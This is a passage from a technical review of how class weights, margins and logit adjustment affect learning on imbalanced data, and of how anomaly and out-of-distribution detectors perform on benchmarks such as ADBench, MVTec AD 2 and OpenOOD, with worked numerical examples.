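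Training approaches the limit very slowly. Xu and colleagues' bound on the remaining distance shrinks as one over the logarithm of the number of steps, so halving the distance left after a thousand steps could take a million steps in total. They also extended the result to the margins of certain nonlinear networks and showed that example weights keep their effect on any part of the data that a linear classifier can't separate.

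### Weights and learning speed

Even if the weights don't affect where training ends, they may affect the order in which a network learns. To study this, Zhao and Thrampoulidis built a small model that leaves out the input images. Each training example has its own adjustable vector in place of the features a large network would compute, and a matrix W turns that vector into class scores. They assume the network is flexible enough to produce any features that lower the loss. They use squared error instead of cross-entropy to keep the mathematics solvable.

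The correct answers form a table with one row per class and one column per example. Singular value decomposition splits this table into independent patterns and gives each a singular value σ, which measures its size. With two common and two rare classes, an imbalance ratio of R and one example per rare class, there are three patterns:

- The distinction between the common classes has σ = √R.
- The distinction between common and rare classes has σ = √((R + 1)/2).
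- The distinction between the rare classes has σ = 1.

If the parameters start at a small size e^(−δ), the model has learned the following fraction of pattern i by time t:

aᵢ(t) = 1 / (1 + (σᵢe^(2δ) − 1) · e^(−2σᵢt))

This fraction stays near zero and then rises sharply to one. For a very small starting size, the rise comes at a time proportional to 1/σᵢ. A weighting multiplies each pattern's speed by a factor λᵢ, so the learning time becomes proportional to 1/(σᵢλᵢ).

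Zhao and Thrampoulidis made the weights inversely proportional to the square root of class frequency. When R = 100, common examples then have a weight of 1.005 and rare ones 10.05. The table gives the learning times relative to the time unweighted training needs to tell the rare classes apart:

| Distinction | Unweighted | Square-root weights |
|---|---|---|
| Between common classes | 0.100 | 0.0995 |
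| Between common and rare classes | 0.141 | 0.129 |
| Between rare classes | 1 | 0.0995 |

The unweighted model learns to tell the common classes apart ten times sooner than the rare ones, while the weighted model learns both distinctions at the same time. Full inverse-frequency weights of 1 and 100 would overcorrect, since by the same formula the model would learn to tell the rare classes apart ten times sooner than the common ones. The weights affect only the course of training, because the finished model fits the training labels perfectly in every case.

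A small experiment trained a three-layer convolutional network on MNIST images of handwritten digits, with 100 images of each of two digits and 10 of each of two others. When all examples had equal weight, the network could distinguish the two common digits by step 40, common digits from rare ones by step 150, and the two rare digits at step 183. When rare examples had more weight, it could make all these distinctions by about step 70. These step counts are for the training images, but accuracy on rare digits in the test images also improved much earlier with the added weight.

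The order matches the small model, but the timing doesn't match closely. For R = 10, the model predicts that the second distinction takes 1.35 times as long as the first, and the third 3.2 times as long. The measured ratios are 3.75 and 4.6. The experiment also used cross-entropy and full inverse-frequency weights, which the analysis doesn't cover. When 0 and 1 were the rare digits, the weighted network classified them correctly from the start, probably because they are easy to tell apart. Weighting sped up learning of the rare digits in every combination that Zhao and Thrampoulidis tried.

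### Stopping early and limiting steepness

The obvious remedy is early stopping, which ends training while the weights still have an effect. Wang and colleagues found that it improved the test accuracy of weighted networks. Byrd and Lipton asked whether there is a principled way to choose when to stop, and the theory doesn't provide one. Engineers usually decide by testing on held-out data, which may contain few rare examples. If there are ten, a measured accuracy of 50% on them has a standard error of 16 percentage points.

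L2 regularisation adds a penalty on the squared size of the parameters, so the classifier can't keep getting steeper. In Byrd and Lipton's experiments it restored part of the weights' effect, but they objected that the size of the effect then depends on a seemingly unrelated setting. In the payments example, a weight of 99 moves the boundary by 0.46 or by 0.046, depending on how steep the classifier can get under the penalty. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, doesn't limit the size of the parameters, and it didn't restore the effect.

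Batch normalisation, which rescales the values passed between layers, also preserved some effect of the weighting in a residual network after 1,000 epochs. When Byrd and Lipton removed batch normalisation, the effect faded as before. They couldn't establish why batch normalisation preserved it.

### Losses with polynomial tails

Wang and colleagues attribute the fading effect of weights to the shape of the loss. With an exponential loss, multiplying an example's loss by 99 has the same effect as subtracting 4.6 from its margin, and that difference becomes negligible as margins grow. They propose a loss that falls more slowly, in proportion to 1/m^α when the margin m is large.

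In the payments example with α = 1, the best boundary satisfies (1 − c)/(1 + c) = √w, so a weight of 99 puts the boundary at −0.82 at any steepness. Wang and colleagues proved that, for linear classifiers on separable data, the limit of training with such a loss depends on the weights.

They also asked which weight is best when the data have many more dimensions than examples. They assumed two clusters with centres at right angles and a test set with equal numbers of examples from each. For α = 1, the theorem requires a weight between half and twice the cube of the imbalance ratio.

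The cube comes from the geometry of high dimensions, where training examples are nearly at right angles to one another, so an example's margin depends mostly on its own coefficient k in the classifier. Minimising Σ w/k while holding Σ k² fixed makes k proportional to the cube root of the example's weight w. If one class has R times as many examples, the two classes' coefficients have equal sums when each rare example has R³ times the weight of a common one. With these weights, the error falls to zero as the problem grows, provided the cluster centres move apart fast enough. The maximum-margin classifier's error is at least one in eight when the imbalance is severe.

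For an imbalance ratio of 100, the theorem requires a weight of about a million. In their first experiments with real networks, Wang and colleagues raised the weights to powers of 1.5 and 2, the highest that kept training stable.

### Margins that depend on the class

Another remedy is to require a wider margin around rare classes, because it is hard to tell from a few examples how far a class extends. According to *Long-tailed Visual Recognition via Gaussian Clouded Logit Adjustment* (2023), Cao and colleagues proved that the margin should be inversely proportional to the fourth root of class frequency. At an imbalance ratio of 100, the rare class's margin should therefore be about 3.2 times as wide as the common class's.

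During training, their method subtracts a fixed amount from an example's score for its correct class, with a larger amount for rarer classes. For an exponential loss, subtracting b is equivalent to weighting the example by e^b. Wang and colleagues point out that this correction therefore also fades without regularisation or early stopping.

Multiplying scores works differently. If the loss in the payments example uses a third of each fraud's margin, the boundary approaches −0.5 as the classifier gets steeper, which leaves three times as much room around the frauds. In *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization* (2021), Kini and colleagues proved that multiplicative adjustments give linear classifiers larger margins for minority classes. Their vector-scaling loss combines multiplication with addition. Wang and colleagues object that such work gives little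 guidance on choosing the multipliers.

### Logit adjustment

Logit adjustment, which Menon and colleagues proposed in 2020, can improve balanced accuracy without any change to training. *Long-Tailed Partial Label Learning via Dynamic Rebalancing* (2023) derives it from Bayes' rule, by which P(y | x) is proportional to P(x | y) · π_y. If all classes were equally common, the probability of class y would be proportional to P(x | y) alone, and so to P(y | x)/π_y. To minimise balanced error, the model should therefore choose the class with the largest value of

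z_y − log π_y

where z_y is the logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability.

Suppose 1% of payments are frauds and the model gives a payment a probability p of being one. The adjusted rule reports fraud if

p/0.01 > (1 − p)/0.99

which simplifies to p > 0.01. The threshold has moved from 0.5 to 0.01. Weighting frauds by 99 leads to the same decisions when data are unlimited, because the model then reports 99p/(99p + 1 − p), which exceeds 0.5 exactly when p exceeds 0.01.

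The new rule flags even a payment with a 3% chance of fraud. It minimises the total cost of errors only if missing a fraud costs 99 times as much as a false alarm. Anyone who knows the real costs can calculate a better threshold from them.

The adjustment can also go into the training loss, by adding log π_y to each logit. *Solutions for Fine-grained and Long-tailed Snake Species Recognition in SnakeCLEF 2022* (2022) describes both versions, with the logarithm multiplied by an adjustable factor. The most common snake species in its data had 6,472 images and the rarest had 5, so a factor of 1 shifts their logits by 7.2 relative to each other. When the adjustment is in the loss, its effect fades in the same way as the effect of weights.

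Adjusting after training requires accurate probabilities. A network trained for very long may give almost every input a probability near 0 or 1, so moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.01 changes few decisions. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) proposes dividing each class's predicted probability by the average probability the trained model gives that class, which can differ from the class's frequency in the training data.

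The derivation also assumes that P(x | y) is the same in training and in use. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) questions this assumption for rare classes, since a few training examples may not represent the cases that arise in use. If all the training frauds came from one gang, adjusting the threshold would not teach the model about another gang's methods.

### Retraining only the last layer

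Engineers often keep a trained network's features fixed and retrain only its last layer, which is a linear classifier with far fewer parameters. The retraining examples are then often inseparable, so weights keep their effect. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, calculated the best weight for this case. They assumed squared error and two classes with equal, spherical bell-shaped distributions. With d features, n examples, a rare class that makes up a share π of them and an imbalance ratio R, the weight that equalises the error rates of the two classes is

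ρ = R + (R − 1) · (d/n)/(2π − d/n)

This weight also minimises the larger of the two classes' errors if raising a class's weight always lowers that class's error and raises the other's, as it did in their simulations.

With unlimited data, the second term vanishes, which leaves the usual inverse-frequency weight. With less data, the best weight is larger. For instance, when 20% of examples are rare and there are five examples per feature, the formula gives a weight of 7 instead of 4. The formula works only if the number of rare examples is more than half the number of features (d/n < 2π); otherwise, no weight equalises the errors.

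The theories imply very different weights for an imbalance ratio of 100. Equal learning speeds in Zhao and Thrampoulidis's model require a weight of 10, and balanced accuracy with unlimited data requires 100. Last-layer retraining with 100 examples per feature requires about 200, and the polynomial-tailed loss about a million. The right weight therefore depends on the model, the loss and the amount of data, as well as the class frequencies.

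Stromberg and colleagues also compared weighting with discarding common examples until the classes are equal in size. If the class centres in their example are four standard deviations apart, their formulas give an error of 5.5% with the best weight and 9.1% after discarding. Discarding worked better than weighting in Byrd and Lipton's results, but their networks could separate the training data, so the weights had little lasting effect.

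To test the formula on real images, Stromberg and colleagues retrained the last layer of a residual network to recognise straight hair in celebrity photographs and to tell CIFAR-10 aeroplanes from trucks. Most features were irrelevant, so they counted as dimensions only the directions that together explained 99% of the variance, three for the faces and two for the vehicles. With 20 retraining examples, the formula's weight gave a lower error on the worse class than the inverse-frequency weight. With 1,000 face photographs, the two weights are nearly the same, and neither was the best in practice. They suspect that this was due to a small difference between the retraining and test data, or to poor generalisation. They also describe their way of counting dimensions as heuristic.

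## Benchmark tests of detectors that learn only from normal data

Weights and margins help only with rare cases that are in the training data. A factory starting a new production line may have thousands of pictures of good parts and none of broken ones, so its detector has to learn from pictures of good parts alone. According to the impossibility proofs, no such detector can work for every kind of anomaly. Benchmarks measure how well a detector works on the kinds they include.

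### Four ways to learn what is normal

One-class methods draw a boundary around the normal data. The simplest version looks for a sphere with centre c and radius R that minimises

R² + C Σ max(0, ‖xᵢ − c‖² − R²)

The first term keeps the sphere small, and the second adds a penalty for each training point left outside it. A point's anomaly score is its distance from the centre, c. Few datasets are spherical, so Deep SVDD trains a neural network to map normal inputs close to a fixed centre. The network could also achieve this by mapping every input to the centre, including anomalies. To prevent this, *Mitigating Long-Tailed Anomaly Score Distributions with Importance-Weighted Loss* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) follows the usual advice and removes the constant terms from the network's layers, since these would let it output the centre whatever the input.

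Isolation forest, a method from 2008, relies on anomalies being few and different. The algorithm picks a feature at random, splits the data at a random value between the smallest and the largest, and repeats this on each part until every point is alone. A point's path length h is the number of splits it takes to isolate it. The score is

s = 2^(−E[h]/c(n)), with c(n) = 2(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1)) − 2(n − 1)/n

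where E[h] is the average over many random trees and c(n) is the typical path length for n points.

Suppose four payments are £10, £20, £30 and £100. The first split has a 78% chance (70/90) of falling between £30 and £100, which isolates the £100 payment. Over all possible sequences of splits, the average path length is 1.24 for the £100 payment and 2.88 for the £20 one. Since c(4) is 2.17, their scores are 0.67 and 0.40. Scores near 1 suggest an anomaly, and scores below 0.5 suggest a normal input. Like density, the result depends on the scale. On a logarithmic scale, the first split isolates the £100 payment only 52% of the time.

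An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a narrow layer. Its anomaly score is the reconstruction error ‖x − f(x)‖². Suppose normal inputs are pairs of equal numbers, and the narrow layer keeps only the average of each pair. The pair (3, 3) comes back unchanged, while (3, 5) comes back as (4, 4), an error of 2. But (1000, 1000) also has an error of 0, even if the training data contained nothing above 10. The Diffusion Transformer that restored unfamiliar textures had the same weakness.

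The fourth approach compares small patches of an image with stored patches from normal images. *TailedCore* (Jung, Park and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known version, PatchCore. A pretrained network turns each normal patch into a list of features. PatchCore then stores a representative subset, favouring patches that differ most from those already chosen. A new patch's score is its distance to the nearest stored patch, and an image's score is the highest among its patches. One scratched patch is therefore enough to flag a part, and the patch scores show where the scratch is.

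### Tables of data

*ADBench* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2022) compared 30 algorithms on 57 datasets from fields such as finance and healthcare. Fourteen algorithms were unsupervised and used no labels. Seven were semi-supervised and could learn from a few labelled anomalies, and nine were supervised classifiers. The unsupervised algorithms didn't learn from normal data alone, because the training data contained unlabelled anomalies in the same proportion as the test data.

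Han and colleagues ran every algorithm with its default settings and found that none of the unsupervised ones was statistically better than the rest. Deep SVDD did worse than several simpler methods, which they attribute to the difficulty of training and tuning deep networks without labels.

Most semi-supervised methods beat the best unsupervised one when only 1% of the training anomalies were labelled (three out of 300, for example). Their median AUROC was 0.76 with 1% labelled and 0.81 with 5%, compared with 0.61 and 0.73 for the supervised classifiers, most of which needed 10% to beat the best unsupervised method. The labelled anomalies came from the same datasets as the test anomalies, so these figures don't show how much labels help in detecting new kinds of anomaly.

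Han and colleagues also generated artificial anomalies of known types. Comparing each point's density with that of its neighbours worked best for anomalies that stand out only locally, and measuring distance to the nearest neighbours worked best for those scattered over the whole range of the data. For both types, the best unsupervised method beat most methods that used labels. This was not true of clustered anomalies, where a few labelled examples represent the rest well. Choosing the right method therefore requires knowing what the anomalies will look like. However, the artificial types probably match the assumptions of particular algorithms more neatly than real anomalies would.

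When Han and colleagues repeated each anomaly six times in the training and test data, the median AUROC of unsupervised methods fell by 16%, while that of the other methods barely changed. If the same fault recurs on a production line, an unsupervised detector may come to treat it as normal.

These results date from 2022, but newer algorithms don't always do better. Lee and colleagues tested how well several algorithms found foreign objects in images of almonds, garlic stems and pistachios, with 224 wavelengths recorded at each pixel. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is about 0.09 for random scores because 8.9% of the test data were anomalies. A plain autoencoder scored 0.80 and Deep SVDD 0.76, while the more recent SLAD and Deep Isolation Forest scored 0.45 and 0.05. The test used a single training image per food, so it's weak evidence about other data.

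### Industrial photographs

MVTec AD, a widely used benchmark for factory inspection, was created by the machine-vision company MVTec. It has over 5,000 photographs in fifteen categories, with no defects in the training images. *A Comprehensive Library* (2025) reports that PatchCore has an image-level AUROC of 98.8% on it. Even with that score, a detector can raise mostly false alarms when defects are rare. *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* (2025) notes that the leading models often differ by less than one percentage point in how well they locate defects, which is too little for a meaningful comparison.

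The 2025 successor, MVTec AD 2, has eight new products, including transparent vials and shiny metal cans, under several kinds of lighting. MVTec keeps the correct answers for the main test images secret. The main measure is the pixel F1 score, 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of flagged pixels that are defective and R is the share of defective pixels that the detector flags. Heckler-Kram, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Reality*, report the results of a contest on this dataset, and Roming, Lehnerer and colleagues (2026) improved on the winner with *SuperADD*:

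| Method | F1, same lighting as in training | F1, mixed lighting |
|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| MSFlow, the best earlier method under training lighting | 21.8% | 9.0% |
| ISVL, the 2025 winner | 53.81% | 51.43% |
| SuperADD (2026) | 57.42% | 54.35% |

PatchCore's score fell from 98.8% to 3.7% partly because the measure changed. Even on the older benchmark, its pixel F1 was only 61.0%, with the threshold chosen in hindsight to maximize it. In the contest, entrants had to fix their thresholds before learning their scores.

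SuperADD works on the same principle as PatchCore, but it uses a much newer pretrained network, varies the brightness of its training images and fills gaps in the regions it flags. Four of the five valid contest entries, including the winner, instead built on INP-Former, a reconstruction method. Neither approach is clearly better on this evidence. Heckler-Kram and colleagues attribute much of the progress to large pretrained networks.

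Scores again varied widely around the averages. SuperADD scored 88% on fabric but 12% on cans, and only 0.4% on cans under mixed lighting. Some defects on the cans are barely visible to people. SuperADD also often failed to detect missing parts, such as the contents of an empty vial, perhaps because a patch showing empty background looks normal on its own.

The effect of a lighting change depends on the measure. *Reproducing INP-Former* (2026) tested two versions of that model under shifted lighting. The first lost 5.1 percentage points of image-level AUROC and the second lost 1.7. But the second lost more accuracy in locating defects, 9.3 points compared with 4.3 for the first.

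When *Visual Prompting Meets Feature Reconstruction-Based Anomaly Detection with Dual-Teacher Supervision* (2026) replaced the plain backgrounds in MVTec AD with random textures, popular detectors lost between 1.7 and 16 percentage points, and their ranking sometimes changed. On *Kaputt* (2025), a dataset with much more varied items and poses, no anomaly detector exceeded an AUROC of 57%, close to guessing. Baitieva, Bouaouni and colleagues (2025) object in *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* that popular datasets typically contain artificial defects made in a laboratory, and they report that new methods often fail in production.

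### Rare products and hidden defects

Most of these tests assume that the training images are free of defects and show each product equally often. A real factory may make one product far more often than another, and its "normal" images may include a few defective parts. *Long-Tailed Anomaly Detection with Learnable Class Names* (2024) tested UniAD, a single detector for many products, and found that it performed well on MVTec AD but badly on rare products when some products had far fewer training images than others.

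Rare products and hidden defects call for opposite remedies. A detector that remembers every unusual patch will accept defects, and one that discards unusual patches will flag rare products. Jung and colleagues call this the tail-versus-noise trade-off. To measure it, they pooled all the MVTec AD products without product labels, left six with all their images and cut the other nine to four images each. They then added defective images of the common products until these made up 10% of the training set. The table gives the image-level AUROC:

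| Method | Rare products | Common products |
|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 92.2% | 71.2% |
| SoftPatch | 67.7% | 97.5% |
| TailedCore | 95.8% | 95.3% |

SoftPatch is a version of PatchCore that discards the 15% of patches that look most like outliers. This removes defects, but also most of the patches from rare products. The defective training images were also in the test set, so their distance to a memory that contains their own patches is close to zero. That probably makes PatchCore look worse than it would on new defects of the same kind.

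TailedCore uses the fact that a defect usually changes only a small part of an image, while a rare product looks different as a whole. It averages each image's features into a single vector, then estimates how many training images show the same product. For each image, it finds the largest angle between that image's vector and any other, and considers only the images within half that angle. The nearest 85% of these are the image's neighbours. TailedCore counts the neighbours of each neighbour in the same way and takes the most common count as the size of the product's class.

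A sharp bend in the sorted estimates of class size separates the rare products from the common ones. TailedCore cleans its memory as SoftPatch does, then adds patches from the rare products back in. In a version of the test with more gradual differences in frequency, adding these patches back raised AUROC on rare products from 82.2% to 96.6%. Across all the experiments, the selection missed 0.1% of the rare-product images and wrongly included 5% of the defective images.

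The advantage is smaller in harder cases. On VisA, another industrial dataset, TailedCore scored 83.0% on rare products with one image of each. AnomalyCLIP, which relies on a pretrained model of images and text, scored 83.3%. TailedCore also assumes that every image of a rare product is normal. If a part is so badly deformed that the whole image looks different, the method may mistake the part for a rare product and store the image as normal.

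### Weighting rare normal items

Lee and colleagues change the training loss to give rare normal items more weight and bring their anomaly scores closer to those of other normal items. They argue that if an autoencoder's errors on m features are independent and follow a bell curve with variance σ², the anomaly score has mean mσ² and variance 2mσ⁴, and its distribution approaches a bell curve as m grows. Rare normal items get high scores, which stretch the right-hand side of that curve.

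For each batch of examples, it calculates the scores s and transforms them with the Box–Cox formula b = (s^λ − 1)/λ. It chooses λ to make the new scores as close to a bell curve as possible, without changing their order. Then it fits a bell curve to each set of scores and gives each example the weight

w = p_b(b)/p_s(s)

Suppose a score lies three standard deviations above the mean before the transformation and two after it. If the two curves are equally wide, the weight is e^(−2)/e^(−4.5), or about 12. The method caps weights at 20 or at four times the skewness of the scores (a measure of their lopsidedness), whichever is lower. With a skewness of 1, the cap reduces this weight to 4.

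These weights compare the densities of two different quantities, s and b, whereas true importance-sampling weights compare two probabilities of the same outcome. Measuring b in different units would change all the weights. Although Lee and colleagues present them as importance-sampling weights, it is therefore better to judge the method by its results than by the theory of importance sampling.

In the paper's image tests, one class was the common normal class, a second normal class had 1/200 as many examples, and the remaining classes were anomalies. With Deep SVDD on handwritten digits, weighting raised the average AUROC from 0.725 to 0.768. This gain of 0.043, the one given in the abstract, is the largest of eight average gains. The other seven, including those on the food images, range from 0.001 to 0.031.

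There is also little evidence for the mechanism. Making one of two normal digits ten times rarer raised the skewness of the log scores only from 0.504 to 0.524. The published AUROCs don't separate rare normal items from common ones, so they can't show whether the rare ones caused fewer false alarms. If the training data contained hidden defects, these would probably get high scores and extra weight too, so the model would learn to reproduce them. TailedCore, by contrast, is designed to distinguish defects from rare normal items.

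### Setting a threshold without anomalies

AUROC compares rankings, so a detector can get an excellent score without a threshold, but an inspector on a production line needs one. SuperAD, the predecessor of SuperADD, used the threshold that gave the highest F1 on labelled test images of each product. This method isn't possible when no defects are available.

To choose a threshold, Roming and colleagues set aside one eighth of the normal training images, scored their patches, and multiplied the 95th percentile of these scores by a constant. Constants between 1.3 and 1.5 worked well in their experiments, and better than the 99th percentile without a multiplier. The threshold is calculated from normal images, but judging which constant worked well required test images with defects. On one metal sheet, the threshold was too high, so the detector missed part of a scratch.

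With enough normal data, an engineer can at least check a detector's false-alarm rate. By the rule of three, the engineer would need to test about 30,000 good parts without a false alarm to show that the detector flags fewer than one in 10,000. MVTec AD 2 has only 4,705 normal images, according to *Visual Anomaly Detection under Complex View-Illumination Interplay* (2025).

You can't estimate the share of defects a detector misses from normal data alone. If the anomaly scores of good parts follow N(0,1), a threshold of 3 flags about 0.13% of them. The same threshold catches 84% of defects if their scores follow N(4,1) but only 16% if they follow N(2,1), and the normal data are identical in both cases.

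## Benchmark tests of detectors built on trained networks

Many systems already contain a classifier that sorts inputs into known classes. Engineers may also be able to use its internal numbers to detect inputs that belong to none of those classes, with almost no extra computation. An early comparison, *OpenOOD* (2022), reports that among methods that use no extra data, those that add a score to a finished classifier generally outperform those that retrain it.

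### Scores from a classifier's output

A classifier computes a logit z_k for each class k, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Three common scores use nothing else:

- Maximum softmax probability (MSP): max_k e^(z_k) / Σ_j e^(z_j)
- Maximum logit: max_k z_k
- Energy: −log Σ_j e^(z_j)

A low MSP, a low maximum logit or a high energy suggests an anomaly. The scores can disagree, as they do for these two inputs to a classifier with three classes:

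| Logits | MSP | Maximum logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 9, 1) | 0.73 | 10 | −10.3 |
| (2, 0, 0) | 0.79 | 2 | −2.2 |

The second input has a higher maximum softmax probability (MSP) because its largest logit is well above the others. The first input has much lower energy, which indicates a more familiar input, because two of its logits are large. MSP depends only on the differences between logits, so adding 8 to every logit of the second input leaves its MSP at 0.79 but lowers its energy to −10.2.

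The usual training loss also depends only on those differences, so it doesn't directly reward large logits on familiar inputs. The energy score therefore works only to the extent that familiar inputs happen to produce larger logits than unfamiliar ones.

### Scores from a classifier's features

The layer before the logits turns an input x into a list of features e(x). The Mahalanobis distance treats the training features of each class as a bell-shaped cluster. Each cluster has its own centre μ_c, and all of them share a covariance matrix Σ, which records how widely features vary in each direction. The anomaly score is the squared distance to the nearest centre:

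D²(x) = min_c (e(x) − μ_c) Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ

Suppose features have a standard deviation of 1 in one direction and 10 in another. A point 5 units from its nearest centre scores 25 if it lies in the first direction, but 0.25 if it lies in the second.

Nearest-neighbour detectors store the training features and score an input x by the distance ‖e(x) − e_(k)‖, where e(x) is the input's feature vector and e_(k) is the k-th closest stored one. They do not assume that the features form bell-shaped clusters. PatchCore applies the same method to image patches.

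### Results on a standard benchmark

*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) set up a widely used test for detectors built on ImageNet classifiers. The normal inputs are 45,000 ImageNet photographs, and the out-of-distribution inputs come from five collections of pictures that belong to none of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Researchers tune their detectors on separate images, because earlier work had often tuned them on the test images.

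Two of the five collections count as near-OOD and three as far-OOD. Zhang and colleagues sorted them by how well existing detectors did on them, so "far" partly just means easy. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) gives these results for a ResNet-50 on the far-OOD collections. The first four columns of figures are FPR@95:

| Score | iNaturalist | Textures | OpenImage-O | Average | Average AUROC |
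|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 43.34% | 60.87% | 50.13% | 51.45% | 85.23% |
| Energy | 31.30% | 45.77% | 38.09% | 38.39% | 89.47% |
| Mahalanobis | 73.81% | 42.79% | 72.15% | 62.92% | 74.25% |

Mahalanobis distance is the best of the three on textures and by far the worst on the other two collections. Zhang and colleagues also found that no method was always best.

Near-OOD inputs are harder to detect than far-OOD inputs. In another comparison on the same five collections, *RankOOD* (2025) reports an FPR@95 for MSP of 54.82% on the near-OOD collections and 35.43% on the far-OOD ones. *OpenOOD* lists nearest-neighbour distance among the methods that do well on near-OOD inputs. It also reports that DRAEM and CutPaste, two detectors designed for factory photographs, did well on far-OOD inputs.

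### Features that leave out the difference

Li and colleagues argue that classifier-based detectors are misconceived because a network trained only to tell cars from trucks, for example, doesn't need to learn what distinguishes either from a dog. Feature-based scores measure whether an input's features are unusual, and logit-based scores measure whether its label is uncertain, but neither measures whether the input comes from a different source than the training data.

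A small residual network trained on CIFAR-10 photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks had a test accuracy of 95%, but its features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with its features for cats. Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. The overlap probably arose because fur, which dogs also have, is enough to distinguish cats from aeroplanes and trucks.

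To measure how well the features of larger networks distinguish normal inputs from OOD ones, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, on labelled features of both kinds of input. This gave it an unfair advantage over ordinary detectors. They then tested it on new examples of each kind, using four ImageNet classifiers and three OOD collections. On the harder collections, even the oracle couldn't cleanly separate the two groups.

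They call the oracle's remaining error, 1 minus its AUROC, irreducible for any feature-based method. No such method can separate inputs with identical features, but the oracle is also limited to a flat boundary. If normal features surrounded the OOD ones, a curved boundary would separate them better. The oracle's error is probably a good estimate of the overlap, but it isn't a strict lower limit on the error of feature-based methods.

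Practical detectors did worse than the oracle, partly because most features are irrelevant to any given anomaly. Li and colleagues kept only the 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions in which the pooled normal and OOD features varied most, using whichever number worked best. This raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. But an engineer would need the anomalies in advance to choose these directions.

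Directions chosen for one collection of anomalies also didn't necessarily work on the others. The hardest of the three collections was ImageNet-OOD, a set of pictures from a larger version of ImageNet that fit none of the usual 1,000 classes. For one vision transformer (a newer type of network), the 32 best directions for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on textures and on iNaturalist. The same problem arose with single numbers, where the best test for anomalies from N(2,1) was nearly the worst for anomalies from N(−2,1).

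### Ambiguous labels and confident mistakes

Logit-based scores have the same problem with overlap, since the classifier computes its logits from the features. A problem specific to these scores is that a normal input can have an uncertain label and an anomaly can get a confident one.

Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, such as a keyboard and a mouse on a desk, so more than one label is reasonable. Li and colleagues used human annotations to pick out these photographs and found that classifiers were much less certain about them than about other normal images. Logit-based scores separated these photographs from ImageNet-OOD images with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

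A small network trained on cars and trucks failed in the opposite way. It confidently labelled dogs as trucks, with scores indistinguishable from those it gave real trucks. Large ImageNet classifiers failed in the same way on pictures of striped textures, where every logit-based score did about as well as guessing.

Li and colleagues then measured FPR@95 for 14 ImageNet models on three OOD collections. On average, MSP wrongly accepted 66.5% of the OOD images, and maximum logit, energy and entropy (a measure of how evenly the probabilities spread over the classes) each accepted over 60%.

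These figures are much worse than those in the table. For a ResNet-50 on iNaturalist, Li and colleagues report an FPR@95 of 70% for MSP, compared with 43% in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*. The two papers may have used differently trained copies of the network or different selections of images. Either way, an engineer can't assume that a published figure will hold for another trained copy of the same network.

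### Training with outliers

An obvious remedy is to show the network some anomalies during training. Outlier exposure does this with the loss

L = E_in[CE(f(x), y)] + α · E_out[CE(f(x′), u)]

where CE is the cross-entropy loss, x′ is an outlier and u is a target that gives every class the same probability. With ten classes, the second expectation is lowest, at 2.30, when the network gives each class a probability of 10%. If the network gives one class 91% and the others 1% each, it rises to 4.15. Training therefore makes the network less confident about outliers, and the hope is that this extends to other anomalies.

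Li and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with α = 0.5 and a set of outlier photographs called TIN-597. Detection improved for most collections of new classes but not for handwritten digits, probably because digits look so different from photographs.

The method also reduced the classifier's accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. Accuracy fell by over 10 percentage points under covariate shift, when the images showed familiar classes but came from other datasets or had distortions such as blur and fog. This makes the method poorly suited to a driving system, which should recognise a pedestrian in fog. The experiment used only one small network, one set of outliers and one value of α, so accuracy may fall less in other settings.

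Results on road scenes are more favourable. *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation with Foundation Models* (Nayal, Salloum and colleagues, 2025) compares methods on RoadAnomaly, a set of 60 photographs in which a detector has to mark the pixels of unexpected objects. RbA, which uses outlier exposure, has an average precision (the area under the precision-recall curve) of 90.28%. cDNP, a nearest-neighbour method that needs no outliers, has 85.60%. The simple method the paper proposes, which groups similar pixels and flags groups with low maximum logits, has 50.02%.

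On a second benchmark, ADE-OoD, RbA again has slightly higher average precision than cDNP (66.82% versus 62.35%). But at the threshold that catches 95% of anomalous pixels, RbA also flags 82% of normal pixels, while cDNP flags 39%. Nayal and colleagues warn that outlier exposure can make a model worse at marking ordinary objects.

Tests of outlier exposure are fair only if the training outliers and the test anomalies belong to different classes. In the first version of OpenOOD, some classes appeared in both, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this turned the test into ordinary supervised classification.

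Another option is to add an "other" class and train the network to put outliers there. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It put bottles and cans in the "other" class because they resemble cups, but it often failed with hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. This approach could work for the kangaroo, which an engineer can anticipate, but it offers little protection against objects that nobody anticipated.

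### Ensembles

An ensemble is a group of networks that learn the same task, usually from different random starting points. Where they disagree, the training data may not have settled the answer. If H is entropy, the uncertainty of the ensemble's average prediction splits into two parts:

H(average prediction) = average of the members' H + disagreement

Suppose one network gives a picture a 90% probability of being a cat and another gives it 10%. The average is 50%, which has an entropy of 0.69. Each network's entropy is 0.33, so disagreement accounts for the remaining 0.37. If both networks give 50%, the entropy of the average is again 0.69, but the disagreement is zero. A detector that uses disagreement can therefore avoid flagging a picture that is merely ambiguous, which MSP can't do.

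Li and colleagues object that disagreement measures a shortage of training data. They argue that with unlimited normal data, only one set of parameters would remain plausible, so the disagreement would vanish even though anomalies would still exist. They tested this by estimating the uncertainty in the last layer of a network that classified aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, and found that detection got worse as the training set grew.

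This argument is convincing for a single layer, which enough data can determine completely. It's less clear that it applies to ensembles of whole networks. Unlimited pictures of cats and dogs determine what a network should answer for cats and dogs, but not for lorries, so different networks could still give different answers for lorries. In practice they may all make the same confident mistake, because training does nothing to make them differ.

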